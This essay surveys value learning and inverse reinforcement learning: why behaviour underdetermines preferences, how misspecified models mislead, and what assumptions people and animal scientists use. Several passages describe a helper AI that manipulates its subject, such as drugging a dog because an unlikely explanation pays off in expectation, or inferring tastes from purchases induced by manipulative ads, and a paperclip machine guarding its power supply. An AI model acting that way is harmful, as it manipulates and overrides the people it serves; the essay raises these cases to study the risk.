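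In general, for every policy the helper could follow, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. Armstrong and Mindermann use this bound, which comes from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues. To prove it, take the reward function R with the widest range between its best and worst possible outcomes. The helper's regret under R is the distance between its result and the best outcome. Under the opposite reward function, −R, the worst outcome becomes the best, so the helper's regret is the distance between its result and the worst outcome under R. The two distances add up to the full range, so at least one of them is half the range or more.

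This bound is for the worst case. If a helper believes that nearly all subjects that turn left want to go left, it can carry this one left and expect to lose very little. But it did not get that belief from the subject's behaviour.

The problem is worse when the helper can also change the subject. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a policy covers every situation, including those in which somebody has manipulated the subject. Suppose a drug makes a dog lie in its basket all day. One explanation that fits this behaviour is that the dog still wants its walks, but the drug has disabled its ability to plan. Another is that the dog has always wanted to lie in its basket whenever it is drugged, and is now doing what it wants. A helper might give the second explanation a probability of only 1%. But if a drugged life is worth 1,000 to the dog on that explanation and 2 on the other, its expected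 value is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 2, or about 12. If an ordinary life with walks is worth 10, a helper that maximises expected reward will drug the dog. The helper need not be malicious or even badly mistaken about the dog, as long as it gives the unlikely explanation enough weight. Armstrong and Mindermann already see a mild form of this in systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from their purchases that they really like the products.

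### Why simplicity does not settle it

Researchers call results of this kind "no free lunch" theorems. Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, is usually an easy remedy. Any number could follow 2, 4, 6, 8 under some rule, but most people answer 10 because the rule that gives 10 is the simplest. One might hope that the same principle would rule out the explanation that a subject always does what it hates.

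Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. They first show that the degenerate pairs are at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair. A program that outputs the simplest compatible pair needs only a short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", to output the policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into a degenerate pair. For the subject that wants nothing, that instruction is to follow this policy whatever the reward, and to set the reward to zero.

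It is just as hard to tell a subject's preferences from their opposites. If the pair (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does a pair in which the reward is −R and the planner reverses any reward it is given before choosing as p would. Reversing both adds at most a few symbols, so the two pairs have nearly the same complexity.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with several supporting arguments, that the account people would consider sensible of a person's goals and how well she pursues them is more complex than the degenerate accounts. A sensible account has to describe how far she falls short of her goals in every situation, and human biases are intricate. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account would have to include the size of that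 effect for each product and each person. The degenerate accounts don't need this detail because they treat the person as always perfectly right, always perfectly wrong, or indifferent.

People also disagree about what counts as a bias. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about risk. Their answers differed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that any particular sensible account contains information about whoever is judging, as well as about the subject. They also note that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

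Other measures of simplicity are not obviously better. Penalising long running times would do little to exclude the model in which the subject wants nothing, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring a simple planner would still allow "pick what you like best", which is as simple as planners get, and requiring a simple reward function would still allow zero, the simplest one. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would eliminate all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow mixtures, such as a subject that wants nothing in half of all situations and wants exactly what it does in the other half.

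### How strong is the argument against simplicity?

It is a theorem that every reward function fits every policy, but the rest of the argument is less secure. Armstrong and Mindermann describe their main claims about simplicity as only "semi-formal", because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible account of human preferences and everything else takes a million symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only "reasonable" ones, in which the short instructions above are still short. That seems fair, since anyone designing the strange language would already have to know the answer, but it doesn't settle how short the instructions must be.

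Small differences in complexity matter because a simplicity prior usually halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit in its program. If one pair needs 20 more bits than another, a tiny difference for a description of a human being, it starts out about a million times less probable. So if the sensible pair happened to be the simplest, even by a few bits, Occam's razor might find it after all. A reviewer raised a similar objection to a draft of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, in comments published by NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper in 2018. The reviewer wanted an upper limit on how large these differences could be, and said that assuming the sensible pair is complex was a strong and unjustified step. The authors' reply persuaded the reviewer to raise the paper's score. Another reviewer complained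 that the paper dealt with human irrationality but included no human data.

A lot depends on the conjecture, and the case for it has a gap. The arguments show that a sensible account of a person is complex, but for the conjecture to hold, that account must be more complex than the person's policy, which is also complex because a brain produces it. If brains work by storing wants and then planning how to fulfil them, the shortest program for someone's behaviour might already contain the sensible pair. The degenerate pairs would then need slightly longer programs, because a program has to build them from the behaviour.

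One reply is that a sensible pair of wants and planning method also specifies which of the person's acts are mistakes. The policy doesn't include this information, so adding it must lengthen the description unless there is a simple way to derive it from the policy, and nobody has found one. But if the shortest program that produces the policy already computes the person's wants, specifying the mistakes adds no length. Whether it does depends partly on how brains work, and nobody has answered that question. A brain also seems unlikely to divide neatly into one part that wants and another that plans. If there are also habits, moods and reflexes, somebody still has to decide which of them a helper should serve and which it should correct, and finding a shorter program would not settle that.

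Physicists face a similar choice, which raises the objection that the argument proves too much. They explain events by laws acting on initial conditions, but a degenerate physics could have no initial conditions and a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens. Few people think this discredits Occam's razor in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* answers this objection with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence will ever favour either theory over the other, but this hardly matters, because both give the same predictions. A helper, however, needs more than predictions, because it takes the reward function out of the pair and acts on it. Two pairs that agree on everything the subject will do can call for opposite help.

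The difference is less sharp than that, because physicists also want to know what would have happened if things had gone differently, and a bare list of events doesn't include that. Still, the argument about opposites holds against most of these objections. Engineers often describe a machine as minimising a cost function instead of maximising a reward. If someone mistook the costs for rewards, the same program would describe a machine that always does what it most wants to avoid. The two descriptions differ in length by only a few bits, and that difference depends on which convention is shorter to write in the chosen language, so it is a poor reason to believe one of them about a living creature.

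Yet people constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that come from neither observation nor a liking for simple explanations. They call these assumptions, about what counts as a subject's preference and what counts as its error, "normative assumptions". Most people assume, for example, that someone who trips on the stairs did not want to fall. The name recalls the philosopher David Hume's claim that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without further premises. An observer of ants or patients must also make such assumptions, though which ones are reasonable is a separate question.

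### How wrong can a nearly right model be?

Every practical method assumes a planner, and the assumed planner never exactly matches the real one. This mismatch is called misspecification. A small mismatch would matter little if it caused only small errors.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how a subject's behaviour can differ from the standard models of choice without misleading an observer who uses them. The observer has unlimited data and picks a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour if its model were right. They ask whether this reward function has the same best policies as the true one or, as a stricter test, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

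If an observer assumes that the subject always chooses perfectly, any departure from that assumption can lead the observer to infer the wrong best policy. An observer who uses the Boltzmann model will infer the right best policies as long as the subject picks the best action in each situation more often than any other and never entirely avoids any action. The subject's choices don't otherwise have to follow the Boltzmann formula. But to recover the full ranking of policies, the observer can be wrong only about β.

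Suppose a patient likes tea best, then juice, then milk, but chooses tea 50% of the time, milk 30% and juice 20%, perhaps because the milk is always nearest. A Boltzmann observer correctly concludes that he likes tea best but wrongly concludes that he prefers milk to juice. This mistake matters only when there is no tea, because the observer would then give him milk instead of juice.

With unlimited data, any positive β leads to the same ranking. With only five choices, as in the earlier table, β determines how confident the observer should be, so different values led to very different conclusions. A negative β reverses the ranking, however much data there is. The Boltzmann model gives the right ranking despite a wrong positive β only if the subject picks its best option more often than the others, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour cannot confirm this. A strong systematic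 bias breaks this condition. If a dog usually takes the nearer of two bowls although it prefers the food in the other, an observer who treats its errors as random will become surer of the wrong answer as it watches more meals.

All these results classify reward functions as either equivalent or not, so a slight error counts as much as a disastrous one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces this with a distance. The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. At 0.5, the two functions are roughly unrelated.

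They found that for a wide class of models, including the Boltzmann model, arbitrarily small changes in behaviour can correspond to reward functions almost 1 apart. For example, with β = 1, a subject that prefers A to B by 0.02 picks A 50.5% of the time, and one that prefers B by 0.02 picks A 49.5% of the time. An observer whose estimate is off by one percentage point will confuse the two. If the subject really is almost indifferent, this mistake does almost no harm, but the distance does not reflect that because it ignores the strength of preferences. However, a patient who points at two pictures about equally often may have a strong preference and barely control his hand.

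Skalse and Abate also found that if the observer is even slightly wrong about γ, the subject's discount factor, the inferred reward function can be about 0.5 away from the true one. The kitchen example from earlier shows why. The addition to the dog's reward was 9 for entering the kitchen and −1 for every further step there, and with γ at 0.9 its discounted total was zero if the dog stayed forever. An observer who believes that γ is 0.9 will treat reward functions with and without this addition as interchangeable, and may settle on either. If γ is really 0.95, the addition totals 9 − 19 = −10, so a helper that uses it will keep the dog out of the kitchen for no reason. If γ is 0.901, the total is only about −0.1, but an addition 100 times as large would again total about −10. However small the error in γ, some addition is large enough to outweigh the dog's real preferences.

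Being wrong about how the world works has a similar effect. Suppose that pressing a lever gives an animal food half the time and a noise the other half, and that its behaviour implies an average reward of 1 for pressing. The food could be worth 2 and the noise 0, but the average would be the same if the food were worth −98 and the noise 100. If the real chance of food is 51%, the second pair of values makes a press worth −0.98 on average, and a helper that believed those values would take the lever away.

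Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, so one badly matched pair of reward functions is enough for a model to fail. An observer who considers only plausible reward functions may avoid many of these failures, provided that the true one is among them. Google's model of drivers' route choices must also be misspecified, yet it improved route recommendations. Skalse and Abate's results show that being nearly right about how a subject chooses does not guarantee being nearly right about what it wants, so an observer needs some other reason to trust the result. They do not show that preference inference usually fails in practice.

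The result about the world applies even when the stronger party understands the world correctly, because its model must capture how the subject thinks the world works. The subject plans using those beliefs. If a helper knows the true odds of the lever and wrongly assumes that the animal knows them too, its model of the animal contains the wrong odds.

### Options the subject never saw

The observer can also be wrong about which options the subject thought it had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. She does not notice a cheaper packet that has more peanuts but dull packaging. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

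The calculation from the previous section shows how quickly this goes wrong. If she saw only one packet, she would have bought it whatever her tastes were, so her purchase carries no information about which packet she prefers. But a robot that uses β = 1 and a gap of 1 between the packets multiplies the odds that she prefers the flashy one by about 2.7 each time. After five shopping trips, it has gone from even odds to 148 to 1, or more than 99% confidence.

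Freedman and colleagues tested errors of this kind in small simulated worlds containing a goal and lava. A simulated human demonstrated the best path available to her, and a robot inferred her reward function from that path while assuming she had a different list of paths to choose from. They measured regret relative to a robot that had the right list, so negative regret means the wrong list happened to help.

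| Robot's list compared with the human's | Where the best path appears | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves some paths out | On both lists | 0.04 |
| Adds extra paths | On both lists | −0.04 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | On both lists | 0.00 |
| Adds extra paths | Only on the robot's list | 0.23 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | Only on the robot's list | 2.06 |

With only 24 trials for each kind of error, these averages are rough. The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did not change what the robot did. A few led to large regret, though, and the largest in the last row was almost 25. The worst cases arose when the human had only bad paths available and the robot's list contained nothing worse than the one she chose. She picked the path with slightly less lava, but it was the longest path on the robot's list and had the most lava, so the robot inferred that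 she preferred long paths and lava.

In another test, the human took "goal" to mean the place where one stops, so she considered only paths that ended there. This excluded a path that avoided the lava altogether, and she demonstrated a long one that went through lava. The robot assumed that she had considered the better path and rejected it, and its regret was 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming a long list of options, which makes the disasters in the last row less likely. The advice is reasonable when the two parties are roughly equal and the best option is probably on both lists. It is less reassuring when the observer is much more capable, because the observer will notice many options that the subject missed, possibly including the best one. In the experiments, a longer list helped slightly on average when both parties had the best path and did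 harm when only the robot had it.

A subject will be unable to consider some options, however carefully anyone presents them. An ant that walks past the open door of a spaceship cannot represent the trip, so it has not declined to travel. An observer who assumes the ant considered the trip will mistake every ant that walks past for evidence that ants prefer to stay at home.

An observer that credits the subject with options it does not have is unlikely to discover the error, because everything the subject does will already be on the observer's list of options. An observer that has left an option out is easier to correct. As Freedman and colleagues note, it knows its list is wrong as soon as it sees the subject take the missing option, and can then fall back on something safe.

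## Which assumptions can close the gap, and what supports them?

Any reward function can fit any behaviour, so an observer who infers a preference must be relying on some further assumption. The five main candidates are that the subject is broadly sensible, that its mistakes follow a known pattern, that it resembles the observer, that it wants what its drives evolved to get, and that something inside it marks outcomes as better or worse.

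The choice between assumptions matters even for very simple subjects. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) uses an old philosophical example in which a frog flicks out its tongue at a small dark thing crossing its view and swallows a metal ball. The frog made a mistake if it wanted a fly, but it got what it wanted if it was after any small dark moving thing. A helper who believes the second account might feed the frog metal balls.

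### Charity

Philosophers worked on this problem long before computer scientists did. Donald Davidson asked how anyone could interpret a speaker of a completely unknown language. What she says depends on both what she believes and what her words mean, and the interpreter knows neither. Davidson proposed a principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that most of her beliefs are true by the interpreter's own standards and works out the meanings from there.

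In "Radical Interpretation", David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis required the interpretation to make Karl's actions reasonable, given his beliefs and desires. He also required those beliefs and desires to be roughly the ones someone with Karl's history ought to have.

Both requirements are necessary. An observer who assumes only that the subject acts reasonably can rule out the left-turner that hates turning left and the one that wants nothing, but she cannot rule out a want for being strange. If a man walks into a glass door, she could suppose that he wanted to hit it, which would make his action reasonable. She could explain away every apparent mistake this way, by crediting the subject with an odder desire. Lewis's other requirement prevents this, because it makes more sense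 that the man didn't see the glass than that he wanted a bruise.

Charitable interpretation depends on the observer's own idea of what is worth wanting, which is a decent guide to a neighbour's preferences but a poor one to an ant's. If Conitzer's Council decided that a sensible ant would like to see other colonies develop, it would be relying mostly on its own idea of what a sensible ant would want.

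Daniel Dennett tried to make charity work for creatures unlike us. His method, the intentional stance, is to treat a thing as a rational agent with the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its position, and see whether this predicts what it does. Petersen explains Dennett's view with a machine that makes paperclips. Nobody thinks an ordinary one wants to make them, because it stops when the wire runs out. But if it fetched more wire, guarded its power supply, tried new designs and talked people into bringing it metal, at some point it would become natural to say that it wants paperclips.

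More varied behaviour also narrows down what a subject wants. If the frog struck only when a heat sensor also fired, "small dark moving thing" would no longer explain its behaviour, but "small dark warm moving thing" might. If it also had a good sense of smell and a memory, and moved to another pond when somebody kept throwing metal balls at it, it would be hard to deny that it was after flies. An observer can therefore change the subject's surroundings and check whether it notices. This eliminates many of the accounts that charity allows, though it does not get around the impossibility theorem.

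Real frogs are less discerning. Dennett doubts that there is any fact about exactly what such a frog is after, and this does not trouble him. Petersen is increasingly sympathetic to this view. A helper still has to put something in the tank, but it does not matter here whether the frog wants flies or small dark moving things, because a live fly is both. The difference affects how to help only when the options are unusual, such as a dead fly that lies still, which would satisfy the first preference but not the second.

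### A model of the subject's mistakes

Charity does not specify which mistakes a subject makes. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) specified two kinds in advance, namely false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, a form of impatience. In their model, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures the subject's impatience.

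A subject that follows this formula can change its mind as the rewards get closer. With k = 1 and one step per day, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 now, so the subject prefers $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the subject would rather wait the extra day for $110. When the thirtieth day arrives, it will take the $100 instead.

Only some people foresee these changes of mind. Evans and colleagues use the example of Alice, who is walking to lunch. Suppose that a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 16 to her and a doughnut is worth 10, again with k = 1. The café is eleven steps away, and the shortest route passes a doughnut shop after nine. Another branch of the shop is eight steps away in a different direction. When she sets out, the discounted value of the café is 16/12, or 1.33, compared with 1.11 for the nearer branch and 1 for the shop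 on her route, so she heads for the café. One step from the shop, the doughnut is worth 5 and the café, now three steps away, is worth 4, so she has a doughnut. Beth has the same tastes but foresees this change of mind, so she takes a slightly longer route to the café that avoids the shop.

Alice's route makes little sense if she chooses well, because she would have either gone to the nearer branch for a doughnut or kept walking to the café. Evans and colleagues' algorithm calculates how probable many combinations of wants, beliefs, impatience and random error are, given the route. The results imply that Alice either chooses very erratically or fails to foresee her own temptation. In the second case, she must value the café more than the doughnut, because she set off towards it, but not by enough to resist the doughnut. Beth's route is more ambiguous. If there is a closed noodle shop along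 the way, she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed.

In another test, the agent went out three times. It ended up with doughnuts twice and reached the café once, by Beth's route. A model without temptation implies that the agent prefers doughnuts and can explain the café trip only as a random error. When the model included temptation, the algorithm gave a 59% probability that the agent prefers the café, even though it went there less often.

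Evans and colleagues then checked whether people draw the same conclusions. In one experiment, 120 people who had already seen the agent go to the café twice, and knew it had accurate information, rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Without this background, another 31 people explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and their three most common explanations were also the algorithm's top three. In a final experiment, 50 people judged the three trips, and 27 of them (54%) thought the agent preferred the café. A split that close to even could be chance, but if people had simply counted visits, nearly all of them would have said doughnuts.

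These experiments show that the algorithm's inferences somewhat resemble people's in a familiar setting. They don't show that either are correct, and Evans and colleagues want a better standard than human judgement for future work. The algorithm also assumes that Alice's real preference is the one she has before discounting, even though she does want the doughnut more when she is outside the shop. Choosing to serve the preference she had when she planned the trip is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described.

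That decision becomes harder with other species. An animal whose food often disappears overnight may be right to be impatient. Identifying a subject's errors requires some idea of what it wants. Psychologists can ask people whether they regret a choice, but a biologist who sees an ant take a long route has to guess whether it is lost.

A less demanding option is to assume only that the mistakes are small. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) have the observer set an upper limit on how much each subject loses by choosing imperfectly, then keep every reward function consistent with that limit. Suppose a subject picks A seven times in ten and B three times, and loses at most 0.05 per choice on average. If it prefers A, it loses only when it picks B, so it can prefer A by at most 0.05/0.3, or about 0.17. By the same reasoning,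 it can prefer B by at most 0.05/0.7, or about 0.07.

Adding more subjects with the same wants can only shrink the set of reward functions that remain. Kim and colleagues prove that a group of imperfect subjects can be enough to identify the best behaviour even if none of them comes close to it, provided that their behaviour covers enough of the alternatives. But one useless reward function always remains, the one under which everything is worth the same to the subject, because the subject then loses nothing by any choice and so stays within every limit. Setting the limit also requires knowing roughly how much the subject loses by its choices. An employer may know this about her drivers, but it is hard to see how anyone could know it about an ant without already knowing what the ant wants.

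### Subjects that are still learning

Someone new to films may try several genres before she learns that she likes thrillers, so her early choices may be a poor guide to her tastes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about someone like her if the observer sees her choices but not how much she enjoyed them.

In one version, the observer assumes only that the subject's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero as the number of choices grows. The subject's total regret may still increase.

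Under this assumption, a simple method finds the best option. At each step, the observer guesses that the subject wants only whatever it chose last, and acts on that guess. The observer therefore repeats each of the subject's mistakes one step later, and improves as the subject does. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total reward is at most 1 less than the subject's.

But vanishing regret, like perfectly reliable choice, doesn't reveal how strong the subject's preferences are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this with a subject that always picks A, which has no regret whether A is worth 1 and everything else 0, or all the options are worth the same. Similarly, if a dog has slept in the same bed every night for ten years and the bed falls apart, its owner knows which bed it liked best, but not whether another would do.

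A stronger assumption gives a better result. If the subject follows the Boltzmann formula and its estimates of the rewards become accurate over time, the observer can calculate the strength of the subject's preferences from how often it has chosen each option so far. The confused early choices still count, but later ones gradually outnumber them. If the subject learns fast enough, observing a hundred times as many choices reduces the guaranteed limit on the average error by a factor of almost ten. However, the observer must know β and wait until the subject has tried every option at least once, and the guarantee is weak for options the subject rarely picks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that people probably don't fit this description, since such a subject would end up knowing exactly what each option is worth to it but still sometimes choose at random.

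The assumption of vanishing regret is a form of charity that allows the subject to choose badly at first. It suits many animals, because they learn by trial and error, but it works only where the subject experiences the results of its choices. For example, a dog can learn from experience which of two foods it prefers, but not which pet insurance policy it prefers.

### Likeness

In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong returns to the poker game and imagines an Alice who wants Bob but acts in every situation exactly like a woman who wants money. Her friends would misread her however long they watched her. There is nothing contradictory about such an Alice, but she isn't human in the way that people understand humans.

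Her friends never consider this non-human Alice, because people model one another in narrow and very similar ways. For instance, they usually agree on whether somebody is angry, and they usually agree that being drunk makes people less rational. Armstrong therefore calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". An AI would not need to derive the right assumptions from first principles if it could extract the ones people already use. It could then apply them to anybody, whereas learning one person's values would reveal nothing about the next person's.

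*Figuring out what Alice wants part I* mentions several other kinds of evidence that could help separate wants from mistakes, including regret, what people say they value and the stories they tell about themselves. It treats all of these as evidence of the same human judgement about what is rational.

Commenters on *Figuring out what Alice wants* raised two objections. The first is that the proposal replaces one problem with another that is just as hard, because the same theorem applies to working out which assumptions someone uses to interpret others as to working out what that person wants. Armstrong agreed that it is no easier, but he didn't think either task was hopeless. The second objection is that shared assumptions may be wrong. One commenter rejected any AI that would act on his present opinion of somebody else's values, since that opinion might rest on bad information or muddled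 philosophy.

When people agree about what another person wants, their agreement is still some evidence, because they are people too. Alice's friends know from their own lives what it is like to stay in a hand because they want to win. Ant experts have no experience of being an ant, so their agreement about what an ant wants lacks this support.

According to *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, people work out what others want by mentally simulating them, so they may not use explicit assumptions. When two people pick up a table, they usually take the ends that minimize their total walking distance, without discussing it. If one is a despot and the other a servant, both know that the despot gets the nearer end, because each has predicted what the other wants and expects.

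Simulation is one way to supply the missing planner. The observer imagines herself in the subject's position, tries out different wants, and sees which would make her act as the subject did. She doesn't need to be able to describe how she chooses. For example, if she has felt tempted while walking past a doughnut shop, she can understand Alice without having heard of hyperbolic discounting.

The method depends on the observer's mind working like the subject's. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* concedes this and that people often mispredict one another anyway. It also gives some evidence that the resemblance need not be close. Autistic people sometimes compensate for weaker social intuition by building explicit models of others, and may end up understanding them better than most people do. Large language models can often simulate people decently, although their architecture is very unlike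 a brain. But both could learn from a great deal of human speech or writing, and ants provide nothing similar.

An owner who imagines being their dog is probably more accurate about its hunger and fear than about anything resembling guilt. The same method may be worthless for an ant, because someone who tries to imagine being an ant mostly imagines what a person would feel in its place.

### What the drives are for

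Biological function gives the observer a standard of error that doesn't depend on resembling the weaker party. A heart that stops pumping has failed at what hearts are for. Frogs evolved to strike at small dark moving things because most of those things were food, so a frog that swallows a metal ball has made a mistake. An observer can recognize the mistake by knowing how frogs evolved, without being like a frog. This is useful if the stronger party is an AI because, as Conitzer points out, an AI lacks even the evolutionary origin that humans share with ants.

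*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* applies this idea to people. It proposes that an AI should take "human values" to mean the adaptations that shape which outcomes humans prefer. These include a liking for flowers, mild weather, honesty and a good deal of freedom. The same theory predicts when the adaptations will misfire. A craving for sugar and fat served hunter-gatherers well but now gives many people diabetes and heart disease.

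The usual reply is that an organism's goals differ from what natural selection favours. Selection favours whatever leads to more descendants, but most people don't want as many descendants as possible, and a helper that tried to give them that would be dangerous. Petersen says that reproduction is only what nature imperfectly designed humans to achieve. People are drawn to things such as eating, sex and looking after their young, and he thinks these rewards together point at least as well towards something like happiness as towards reproduction.

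*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* avoids the crudest version of this mistake by identifying human values with adaptations rather than with the reproduction they served. But the craving for sugar then counts as a value, so an observer cannot call it an error just because it is bad for the person. To address this difficulty, the paper suggests that in such cases the AI should discuss with people what they would want if they knew more and thought faster, which relies on a different assumption.

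Function is also ambiguous. The frog's strike is for catching flies, getting food, staying alive and leaving offspring, and all four descriptions are correct. A helper who fed the frog through a tube would give it food and keep it alive but deprive it of the chance to catch flies.

The proposal's author acknowledges other limits. Evolved preferences rank only some outcomes. They clearly rule out killing all humans, but give little or no guidance on quantum mechanics or the geography of Jupiter's moons. The author also acknowledges that much of present-day evolutionary psychology consists of plausible stories that are easier to invent than to test. A commenter adds that human values conflict with one another, and that tribalism and the urge to dominate evolved just as fairness did.

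For ants, function may be the best guide available, since biologists can say with some confidence what a scent trail or a nest is for. But most worker ants never breed. Their behaviour evolved because it helps their relatives in the colony to breed, and some of it gets them killed. From this, an observer can learn what a worker contributes to its colony, but can't conclude that the worker prefers to die for it.

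### Looking inside

The impossibility theorem is about policies, so it doesn't rule out telling two subjects apart by how they work inside. In *Figuring out what Alice wants part II*, Armstrong writes Alice as a short computer program to show how. The program estimates her chance of beating Bob from two sources, her strong cards and his confident manner. It then compares the estimate with one half and decides whether to stay in or fold. Changing the source and the direction of the comparison gives four versions of Alice:

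| Source of the estimate | Rule | What Alice does | Natural reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her cards | Stay in if her chance is above half | Stays in | Wants to win and expects to |
| Bob's manner | Stay in if her chance is above half | Folds | Wants to win but expects to lose |
| Her cards | Stay in if her chance is below half | Folds | Wants to lose but expects to win |
| Bob's manner | Stay in if her chance is below half | Stays in | Wants to lose and expects to |

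The Alices in the first and last rows both stay in but want opposite things. Nobody could tell them apart by watching this hand, but anyone who could read the program would see the difference immediately.

Armstrong then points out that this conclusion depends largely on the names given to the program's parts. The program contains only a number that changes with Bob's confidence. The number looks like an estimate of how good his hand is, but if Alice thinks he is an excellent bluffer, it could mean that his hand is poor. In that case, Alice would be folding in order to lose.

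More detail can help settle what the number means. If the number also depends on Alice's own cards, or moves in the right direction when Bob reveals his, it is probably an estimate of who will win. Armstrong's second example comes from Codenames, a game in which players give one-word clues to their teammates. Alice is very wrong about which words Bob associates with each other, and everything she learns makes her more wrong. Taken alone, this part of her mind would be better labelled "the opposite of what Bob thinks". But if it belongs to a larger model that she uses whenever she sees Bob or thinks about him, it is reasonable to say that she is trying to understand him and failing. Armstrong believes that a mind with enough internal detail and enough connections to the world will allow only a few sensible interpretations. Dennett made a similar claim about behaviour, and in both cases simple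 creatures leave the most room for interpretation.

Real brains don't have readable code, so Armstrong had to define what to look for. He did so in the comments on *Figuring out what Alice wants*. People build partial models of real or imagined situations and label some of the possibilities in them as better or worse. He calls such a model, together with its label, a proto-preference. "If someone is drowning, I should help them" could be one. People also have proto-preferences about their own preferences, and he plans to combine all of them into an account of what the person wants.

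The main objection is that someone still has to decide which models and labels count. When Alice imagines what Bob wants, her brain contains a small model of Bob with its own labels. A perfect brain scan would find those labels along with hers, and an observer who mixed them up would give Alice what she thinks Bob would like. Reflexes raise a similar question. Armstrong doesn't think a reflex expresses a value, but he does count a person's attitude to her own reflexes. That seems sensible, but no scan could confirm it. He accepts that treating the labels as real preferences is a normative assumption.

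Another problem is that nobody can do this yet. The commenter who raised most of these objections expected neuroscientists to say that it would not be possible within ten years, and Armstrong admitted that his talk of neuroscience was still mostly science fiction. Even so, the commenter said he was more optimistic about this approach than about any other for learning human values. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* argues that the plan relies too heavily on parts that humans designed and can understand, and suggests relying more on large learned models. But the impossibility theorem would still apply to a large model that learned only from behaviour.

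Mammal brains have enough in common with human brains that researchers can at least look for states that do the same job in both. Ants might not have such states. If an ant follows a scent without representing where it leads, then on Armstrong's definition it has no proto-preference about getting there. Biologists would have to determine whether ants are that simple. If they are, looking inside would show that the preferences the ants' Council has been arguing about don't exist.

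### From people to ants

The five assumptions require different knowledge, and some of it is much easier to get for one kind of subject than for another.

| Assumption | What the observer has to know | People | Other mammals | Ants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | What it makes sense for the subject to want | Works well for everyday wants | Works where behaviour is flexible | Leaves many readings open |
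| A model of mistakes | Which mistakes it makes, and that they are mistakes | Partly known | Known for a few situations at most | Requires knowing what ants want |
| Likeness | Her own mind, and how the subject's differs | Works well, with frequent errors | Some use for hunger, fear and pain | Little or none |
| Function | What the drives evolved to do | Incomplete, and often out of date | A good guide to basic needs | The best guide, but mostly to what helps the colony |
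| Internal structure | Which internal states count as wants | Not yet practical | Not yet practical, but promising | Possibly nothing to find |

Several of the other assumptions depend on likeness, so it matters beyond its own row. An observer who uses charity compares the subject's wants with her own. Evans and colleagues tested their model of mistakes against human judges, and the natural readings of Alice's program are the ones that seem natural to humans. When these methods agree about a person, an observer may therefore be counting the same evidence several times. Function depends least on likeness, so for ants it is the most reliable of the assumptions.

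With a mammal, the observer loses most of her detailed knowledge of errors and some of her ability to simulate. The rest is often enough to infer simple wants, especially since she can change the animal's surroundings and see what it does. If a cow pushes through a heavy gate to reach food, the observer has reason to think it wants the food, whether she relies on charity, function or her own experience of hunger.

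With an ant, she has function and a weak form of charity. If the ant is carrying a crumb home, both support helping it get there, and it matters little whether it wants the crumb, the nest or the next stretch of trail. If the ant is leaving to die defending the nest, its evolved function is to go. She can't use charity to work out whether it would rather stay at home, because she has no idea what it would be sensible for an ant to want.

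## What has been learned by inferring the preferences of animals?

For more than fifty years, animal welfare scientists have tried to find out what animals want. They can offer an animal a choice, change the options and repeat the test for months, so they have had many chances to discover where their inferences go wrong.

Research on animals' preferences grew out of a public argument about farming. In 1964 Ruth Harrison's book *Animal Machines* attacked the way intensive farms treated animals, and the British government set up a committee under Rogers Brambell to investigate. According to *A Decade of Progress toward Ending the Intensive Confinement of Farm Animals*, the committee's report launched the systematic study of farm animal welfare.

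The committee advised against thin hexagonal wire for the floors of battery cages, the small wire cages in which farmers kept laying hens. The wire looked hard on the birds' feet, so the committee recommended a heavier rectangular mesh. In *The preference of domestic hens for different types of battery cage floor*, Hughes and Black (1973) let hens choose, and the hens preferred the wire that the committee had rejected. The thin wire may have supported their feet at more points. The committee's members were well-meaning experts, but they had judged the floor partly by how it looked to a person.

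### Letting the animal choose

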